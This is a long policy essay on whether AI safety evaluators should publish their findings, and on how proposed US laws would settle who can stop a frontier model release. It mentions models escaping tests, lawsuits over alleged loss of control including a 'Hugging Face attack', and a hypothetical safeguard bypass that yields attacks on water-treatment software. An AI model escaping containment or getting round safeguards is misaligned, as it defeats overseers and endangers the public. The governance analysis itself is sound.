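The American government has kept even the rules of its review private. Before officials briefed companies on the voluntary framework in August 2026, the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the document, according to Semafor. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the government had classified the tests and thresholds but not the framework itself. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators asked officials in early October how much the industry had influenced the framework.

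The government has sensible reasons to classify the tests. A hostile government could learn from them which vulnerabilities American agencies care about, and a developer could train its model to pass. These reasons apply less strongly to the procedure. Without revealing any test questions, the government could explain who reviews a model, how a developer can respond to a bad result, and whether officials will publish anything.

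Outsiders can make little use of a review that is not explained. A bank that hears only that officials have examined a model cannot tell what they looked for or whether they were satisfied. Releasing the framework would help the public understand the process but might reveal nothing about particular models, since Executive Order 14409 does not require results to be published.

### Did CAISI stop publishing?

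CAISI reportedly came under pressure to publish less. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a web page about its new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and did not immediately explain why, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

The following month, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out the executive order. The story, which the Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where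 possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He cited the press reports but added no independent confirmation.

CAISI's own publications rule out a complete halt from June onwards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, concluded that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

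Both July reports concern Chinese models, so they do not establish whether CAISI was free to publish about American ones, and a narrower restriction remains possible. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that CAISI had reportedly stopped covering propaganda and censorship in its latest reports on Chinese models. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. None of this confirms that officials gave the order described in June.

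### Objections to publication

Developers may withdraw cooperation if evaluators publish their findings. This is a serious objection wherever access is voluntary, because an evaluator that loses access has no findings to publish. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent shares less when the principal may use the information against him, which is a reason to expect developers to withdraw. The record so far is mildly reassuring. Anthropic and OpenAI continued to work with both institutes after the 2024 reports, and three more developers signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. In June, OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, according to the Wall Street Journal. But the 2024 reports were cautious and appeared after launch. Developers might react differently to a blunt report that lost them a large contract.

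A legal duty to give evaluators access would largely remove this threat. Without one, an evaluator could say in advance that it will disclose any refusal. A developer that refused access would then have to explain why, although customers may not care much about the explanation.

Publication may also help attackers. A detailed account of how testers got around a safeguard is close to a set of instructions, and criminals can learn which model to try from even a brief warning. The Pentagon recently reasoned similarly when its independent weapons-testing office removed its public reports. An official argued that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Two members of Congress objected that the reports help ensure dangerous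 faults get fixed. The department had earlier cut the office's staff by about 74%, and critics suspected that it wanted less oversight.

The Pentagon case illustrates why outsiders find it hard to judge whether secrecy is justified. Publication can be dangerous, but secrecy can also be convenient for officials. Evaluators can reduce the danger by publishing their conclusion and general method without the working attack, and by giving the developer time to fix the flaw first. A fixed deadline would prevent the developer from postponing publication indefinitely. Delaying publication helps less once a model's weights are public.

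Evaluators may soften reports that will be published. If a harsh sentence could cost a developer billions, the developer will fight it, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access may agree to change it. Restaurant inspectors faced a much smaller version of this pressure. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Daniel Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, which made the grades almost useless for choosing where to eat. Government evaluators can also face political pressure, as critics of the American center's ties to the White House have warned.

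Softened conclusions would be easier to detect if evaluators published their scores too, or if two evaluators tested the same model and published separately. The two evaluators' results would sometimes differ for legitimate reasons, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol did, but readers could ask why. Evaluators should also decide what they will report before they see the results, because wording is hardest to negotiate once both sides know how bad the results are.

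Finally, readers may take a missing report as approval, when the evaluator may not have tested the model, may have found no problems, or may have kept a warning private. Suppose 10 of 100 models are unsafe, and an evaluator tests 50 chosen at random, including five of the unsafe ones. It detects three of those five, raises no false alarms, and publishes only its warnings. Of the 97 models without a warning, seven (about 7.2%) are unsafe.

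Readers would learn much more from a public list of the models the evaluator had tested. Of the 47 models it tested without finding a danger, two (about 4.3%) are unsafe, compared with five of the 50 (10%) it did not test. Publishing the list would give attackers nothing useful. The list should name the model version, the test dates and the dangers tested for, because otherwise a developer could present a narrow cyber test as proof that a model is safe overall.

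### Publication and authority in 2026

Britain published findings but had no veto, while the United States restrained releases but published little about its reasons, so neither country's experience fully fits the argument.

UK AISI clearly influences developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. But developers could have fixed these flaws because of the institute's private advice. Showing that publication made the difference would require a case where a developer rejected a private warning, then acted on it once the evaluator published it. None of the disputed releases of 2026 is such a case.

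Kimi K3 is closer to a direct test of what publishing findings changes. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment while Moonshot was planning to release the model's weights by 27 July. According to the passage Khanna quotes, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks. Two governments had therefore issued a public warning before the release, which could not be reversed, but Moonshot went ahead with it.

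This case lacked several conditions that the argument depends on. Moonshot is a Chinese company, so American and British officials had little direct power over it, and many users of open-weight models value having few restrictions. A warning from the same evaluators might carry more weight with an American company that sells to hospitals and banks. Still, the case shows that a public warning from competent evaluators is not always enough to stop a release.

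In the United States, the government's influence over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 came from executive power. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic models days before they went offline, but its evaluations apparently had little effect on the decision, according to Transformer. The article attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president. If that is right, even CAISI's private findings did not give it authority. Publishing them might have strengthened its position within the government, because officials would have had to explain why they disagreed with their own experts.

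Under this argument, publication would also create pressure for due process and legislation. Secrecy created much the same pressure in 2026. Six days after the Fable order, two Democrats and two Republicans asked the Commerce Department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office. In August five Democratic senators complained of a "black-box" process that could drive customers towards Chinese models and asked for a public framework set by statute, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

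Disclosure has added to this pressure, but many of the disclosures came from developers themselves. After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their models had escaped from tests, a bipartisan group of ten representatives urged House leaders to legislate. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* quotes their complaint that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents". Linford (2026), in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*, reports that California sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents in which it had allegedly lost control of its models, including the Hugging Face attack. The suit shows that publicly known incidents can end up in court, but it is weaker evidence that evaluators' reports have this effect, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack itself.

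In June 2026, a House committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill to establish CAISI in law with $20 million a year. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack only in July, so the disclosure cannot have caused the vote. But it may have helped the case for more money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, later cited the attack as proof of the center's importance, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He thought the center needed about $100 million a year.

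Congress may become more active in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and have promised to investigate AI companies, though it is unclear what legislation will follow. Subpoenas could reveal findings that evaluators and agencies have kept private. A statute would have to address publishing findings and stopping a release separately, because an evaluator can have the power to do either one without the other.

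## The main proposals compared on one case

Most proposals for a federal law are meant to settle what happens when an evaluator and a developer disagree about a finding. Suppose a developer plans to launch its best model on a Monday. On the Wednesday before, CAISI reports that it got past the safeguards and made the model write working attacks on software that controls water-treatment plants. The developer replies that older models can write similar attacks and that its account monitoring would catch anyone who tried this at scale. A fix would take two weeks, and the developer still wants to launch on Monday.

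Under present American law it may do so, unless officials find another power to stop it, as they did with Fable 5. Four kinds of statute would handle the dispute differently. Nobody has tried any of them on a frontier model, so nobody knows whether they would work, and several leave out details that would decide the case.

### Duties on the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that a law should apply to large developers rather than particular models. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The company would have duties covering all its risky activities, including how it guards technical secrets and watches for sabotage by staff.

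They prefer this trigger partly because models are hard to define and measure. A law that applies above a certain amount of training computation has to specify whether to count failed training runs, or the computation used to generate training data. It can also miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. A law triggered by dangerous behaviour would be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for that behaviour.

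Ball and Ramakrishnan also compare developers to banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A model's safety similarly depends on the monitoring and security around it.

The paper deliberately leaves the duties open. They could range from requiring a company only to disclose its riskiest activities to having officials inspect it as closely as a nuclear power plant. The paper specifies which companies a law should cover but not who makes the release decision, and its trigger for coverage could be combined with any of the other designs.

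In the middle of their range, a developer would have to follow a written plan for managing risk, appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and consult independent auditors on its riskiest decisions. The developer would still decide whether to launch on Monday, but it would have to apply its plan to CAISI's report and might have to disclose the launch to the public or the government. If officials later thought it had broken its plan, they would have to prove it, and the company could contest any penalty in court. These duties could correct a company that handles warnings badly year after year, but they would do little about a single warning that arrived five days before a launch.

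Some people favor leaving the decision with developers because they dislike what officials did in June. The libertarian Cato Institute objects that nobody knew what had made Fable 5 too dangerous or what would make it safe enough, and that Anthropic had no formal way to appeal. Under this kind of vetting, officials in the invented case might phone the developer on Friday and ask it to wait, without giving it anything in writing to challenge.

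The Cato Institute also claims that companies that avoid the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Fable 5 is poor evidence for this because the government had tested it before launch. If anything, Anthropic's experience suggests that cooperating with the tests gives a developer little protection.

Despite this criticism, Cato supports some regulation. It opposes FDA-style approval as too heavy-handed for a fast-moving technology, but considers the informal system worse in some ways, because a regulator created by Congress would have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. It wants Congress to pass a law that applies only to significant risks and limits officials' discretion, but does not specify whether those officials could stop a launch.

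### Mandatory testing without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. The requirement would begin once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend improvements, but could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and how it had responded to them.

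In this case, the developer could launch on Monday over CAISI's objection, but it could not have refused the test or kept the result secret. This improves on the voluntary agreements. However, OpenAI does not specify whether the result must be published before the launch. If it could be published a month later, water companies would learn of the danger too late to prepare.

OpenAI's proposal would also let the developer launch without penalty if CAISI does not finish its evaluation within a period fixed by law. Suppose CAISI has found the bypass but needs another week to answer the most important question, whether it works on other kinds of software. If the period ends before then, the developer could launch without waiting for the answer.

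Khan (2026) examines the proposal provision by provision in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. She considers this deadline the proposal's central weakness, because the evaluation would restrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. She suggests that a missed deadline should instead lead to a time-limited extension. She notes that the developer would still be liable for severe harm, but that a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. She does see value in the design because it avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers.

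Khan similarly doubts how much the public would learn from developers' own safety reports. Developers could redact them to protect security and trade secrets, categories she considers broad enough to cover almost anything. She proposes that developers file a full version with a regulator and that someone other than the developer settle disputes over redactions. The same arrangement would suit CAISI's findings.

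OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress replaces them before CAISI has working methods, California's SB 53 could lose its force with nothing in its place. Several of the necessary definitions may take years to write. For example, a 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

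OpenAI explicitly opposed a veto. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington to argue against requiring developers to get approval for new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI began a restricted preview of GPT-5.6. In the memo describing approval "customer by customer", Altman told staff that OpenAI had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model", Axios reported. His objection has merit apart from OpenAI's own interests, because an official who clears each customer has many more chances to reward friends and punish critics than one who decides once about the model.

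By September, after the Hugging Face attack and the tests of Astra, OpenAI was asking for more regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. He wrote that governments should set shared safety standards for when AI development should slow or stop, and that the company expected to support bills that materially raised standards, even if it would have designed them differently. But he still presented the June proposal as the way forward and did not ask for a government veto over releases. He also did not propose who should apply the standards for when development must stop.

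### A temporary block

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes barring any model that fails its review from public release. The reviewer could be CAISI or a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). Sexton wants decisions to block or release a model to be "time-bound and reversible" as far as possible.

CAISI could therefore stop Monday's launch, but the memo does not specify for how long, on what evidence, or how the developer could appeal. The law would have to settle these points, which largely determine how severe the power is. Suppose the law let CAISI impose a 30-day hold on reasonable suspicion but required it to prove serious danger to extend the hold. The developer would bear the burden of proof for the first 30 days, and CAISI after that. If CAISI could keep renewing the hold on suspicion alone, the developer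 would in effect need a licence.

A short hold is easier to justify than a refusal because the losses are smaller. Suppose ten days of tests would settle the disagreement, and waiting would prevent the harm if CAISI is right. CAISI puts the chance that the bypass is seriously dangerous at 20%, so waiting is worthwhile on its estimate if the harm would be more than 50 times the loss from a day's delay (10 ÷ 0.20 = 50). The developer puts the chance at 1%, which raises the threshold to 1,000 times. If an attack on a water supply could do 5,000 times as much damage as a day's delay, both should agree to wait despite disagreeing about the risk.

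Sexton would also stage releases so that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get a model first. Water companies might then use the model to look for flaws in their own software before its wider release. The public would learn as much about the evaluation as is practicable, which leaves officials a lot of discretion.

Anthropic has also asked for a government power to block releases, with more conditions. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic 2026), published two days before the Fable order, proposes that a government agency review safety reports from developers and independent evaluators. The agency could act if a required report was missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.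 It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer had corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

Anthropic presents several ways to restrain the agency, and legislators could combine them. The agency might have to go to court for each remedy. It might not be allowed to act on its own view of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could ask for fast judicial review. In an emergency, the agency might be allowed to impose a restriction immediately, but the restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

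If legislators adopted all these limits, CAISI's report might not be enough to stop Monday's launch. The report would count only if CAISI were acting as the independent evaluator and concluded that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, which is a much stronger finding than one bypass. The agency would then have to persuade a court. The wording also refers to risk from models "as deployed", so it is unclear whether the agency could prevent this launch or only respond to it. The public would still learn a good deal, because the evaluator would publish its own review and could disclose most of its concerns.

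If Anthropic's account is accurate, these limits would have ruled out the Fable 5 order, which cited no specific violation and had no court approval. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of wanting strict rules to protect its own dominance. That suspicion is reasonable for any large developer's proposal, but the legal protections would still help smaller companies.

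### Licences and the bills in Congress

Under full licensing, a developer cannot release a model until a public body approves it. A 2023 Senate framework published by Sen. Blumenthal's office would have required companies that build models such as GPT-4 to register with an independent oversight body. To keep a licence, they would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents.

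Its main current version is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced around the start of December 2026. The act would require approval for each advanced model before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system, and IVOs would do the testing.

In this case, the developer could not legally launch on Monday unless the regulator had already approved the model, so a late decision would delay the launch. The developer would have to convince the regulator that the bypass adds little to what attackers can already do. If it could not, it would probably fix the problem and reapply two weeks later. American courts can usually review an agency's refusal, but a lawsuit would take longer than the fix, so the regulator's decision would be final in practice. The public would learn whether the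 model had been approved, but would see the findings only if the law required the regulator to publish them.

Supporters of licensing argue that the government already decides on releases. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as in effect formalising the Trump administration's approach. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, described the launch of GPT-5.6 in similar terms, but relied on a report of a "green light" that the White House disputed. If they are right, a licensing law might mostly add rules to a power that officials already use, rather than create a new one. It would also extend that power to every frontier release, including those officials would otherwise have left alone.

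MONITOR is one of several federal proposals. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) reported in September that members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI. The table lists the main ones that would affect who can stop a release.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developer, audited by IVOs | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
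| FRONTIER Act, revised by Rep. Trahan | IVOs | Government, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside companies | Commerce Secretary |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Not settled in press accounts | Federal government |
| Sanders and Casar bills | A future federal review process | The law itself, until that process exists |

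The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license IVOs, with 180 days to write the main rules, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. If an IVO had made the finding in the invented case, the secretary could have had as little as two days to act. Sexton criticised the bill for not requiring anyone to judge before each release whether it should go ahead.

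The SAFE AI Act, from two Democratic representatives and one Republican, would make a last-minute discovery less likely. Government evaluators would test models against government standards before the company used them internally and again before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. The power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

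In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By December, opinion on overriding state laws had shifted, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would override stronger state laws. Anthropic similarly opposes replacing state laws unless the federal system is at least as rigorous as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework.

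The most restrictive bills come from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that the bills would pause work on AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was running, and would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Under these bills, Monday's launch would be illegal whatever CAISI had found.

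None of these proposals is close to becoming law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that President Trump prefers "self-policing" and has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models, but described their scope and timing as uncertain because of divided government. Lau and colleagues count 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats for Democrats in the new Congress. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican votes in the Senate if every senator voted.

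### Delay and political misuse

The table shows how each design would handle the bypass. Where a proposal leaves a detail open, the entry follows the version described earlier.

| Design | Who decides on Monday's launch | Deadline | Burden of proof | Appeal | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on the company | Developer | None for officials | Officials, if they allege a breach later | Court, against a penalty | Whatever the disclosure duty covers |
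| Mandatory testing, no veto (OpenAI) | Developer | Fixed by law; launch allowed if CAISI misses it | CAISI can only try to persuade | Not needed for launch | Findings and the developer's response |
| Temporary block (Third Way) | CAISI or an IVO | Hold ends on a date the law must set | Developer first, then the reviewer if it wants an extension | Left to the law | As much as practicable |
| Conditional block (Anthropic) | Agency, possibly through a court | Fast track in an emergency | Agency, to show a listed violation | Fast judicial review | Developer's reports and evaluator's review |
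| Licence (MONITOR Act) | Federal regulator | No launch before approval | Developer | Court, probably too late for this launch | Approval or refusal, perhaps findings |

OpenAI's design limits delay most firmly, and licensing limits it least. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* argues that a clear and predictable process would keep safety evaluations from becoming "an unpredictable bottleneck". Sexton notes that companies release frontier models months apart, while the FDA can take years to act. A licensing law could include deadlines too, but it would then need a rule for when the regulator misses one.

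Reviewing frequent updates could cause more delay than reviewing any single launch. A developer that released ten updates a year and waited 20 business days for each review would spend 200 of about 250 business days waiting, unless the reviews overlapped. OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for when an update needs a new test, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a law can define what counts as a new model well enough to set them.

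The proposals rank in roughly the reverse order on the risk of political misuse. An official who issues licences can punish a company just by working slowly, without giving a reason. An official who imposes a temporary hold has to act openly and defend the decision when the hold expires. The court requirement in Anthropic's proposal gives a disfavoured developer the most protection, but makes it harder to stop a dangerous launch in five days. If CAISI can only publish a warning, officials have less power to abuse, although they could still slant the warning or leak it.

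IVOs might reduce political pressure because their staff do not work for the president. In the July FRONTIER Act, however, they would only have reported to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee who would have decided whether to act. None of these designs would automatically stop officials from using export controls as they did against Fable 5. Unless Congress restricted that power separately, a government that lost in court under the new law could still use it.

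### Small developers

Most of the proposals exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan give $1 billion in annual research spending as an example of a threshold. Anthropic would cover companies that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. An earlier bill by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, the draft Great American AI Act, set a much lower threshold of $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

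A start-up with $40 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt under all three proposals. It could launch on Monday with no new federal duty, even if its model had the same bypass and abilities as the large developer's. This exemption matters little while dangerous models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, but it will matter more as training gets cheaper. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense, while Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models built behind the frontier.

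An exemption also ends when a company grows. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up meets when it reaches the frontier. Large developers already have safety teams and experience with evaluators, so the same rules would cost them relatively less. Public funding for the evaluations would lower the cost for start-ups.

### Models that nobody can recall

Now suppose the developer plans to publish the model's weights on Monday. The bypass hardly matters, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals and run it without filters. CAISI would need to judge what the model can do without safeguards. The developer could no longer rely on account monitoring, so to defend the release, it would have to show that older models are just as useful to attackers.

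Any power that begins after release is nearly worthless here, apart from fines, which might deter the next developer. Incident reports would not help much either, since Khan points out that a developer cannot see what happens to a model once its weights are public. Temporary holds have a similar weakness, because officials can reverse a decision to block but not a decision to publish. A hold on open weights should therefore end only when someone has made a decision, not when time runs out.

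Licensing gives the most protection in this case, but it could also do the most damage to open models. Lehane argues that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". Open models help cyber defenders and customers who must keep data on their own computers, and most open models compete on cost and control, not at the frontier. That would justify exempting most of them today. But he also expects open models to approach today's frontier. If the law sets a fixed threshold for dangerous ability, ordinary open models will eventually reach it and the rules will restrict them. If the threshold rises with the frontier, the law will stop covering abilities that it treated as dangerous a year or two before.

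### Foreign models

A veto over American developers does not bind a company in Beijing. Sexton would apply mandatory review to any developer that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, which could keep a foreign company from selling access to Americans. But it would not stop the company from publishing weights abroad, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 after the British and American warning. Ball and Ramakrishnan say governments might restrict the use and possession of powerful models if very dangerous ones spread widely. Such rules would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

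OpenAI proposes a more limited measure that would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, or from buying products that rely on such systems for sensitive work. Foreign developers that wanted government customers would then have a reason to submit their models. The rule would be easy to enforce because the government controls its own purchases, but it would not cover private companies or local utilities.

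Foreign models also affect the dispute over Monday's launch. If a Chinese model that anyone can download already writes the same attacks, delaying the American one by two weeks prevents little harm and sends some customers elsewhere. But if officials accept that argument every time, the world's least cautious developer sets everyone's safety standard. Lehane wants compatible international standards for measuring capabilities and deciding when to slow development. Without them, a regulator could hold the American model until its developer fixed the bypass, while a city's water company installed the foreign one.
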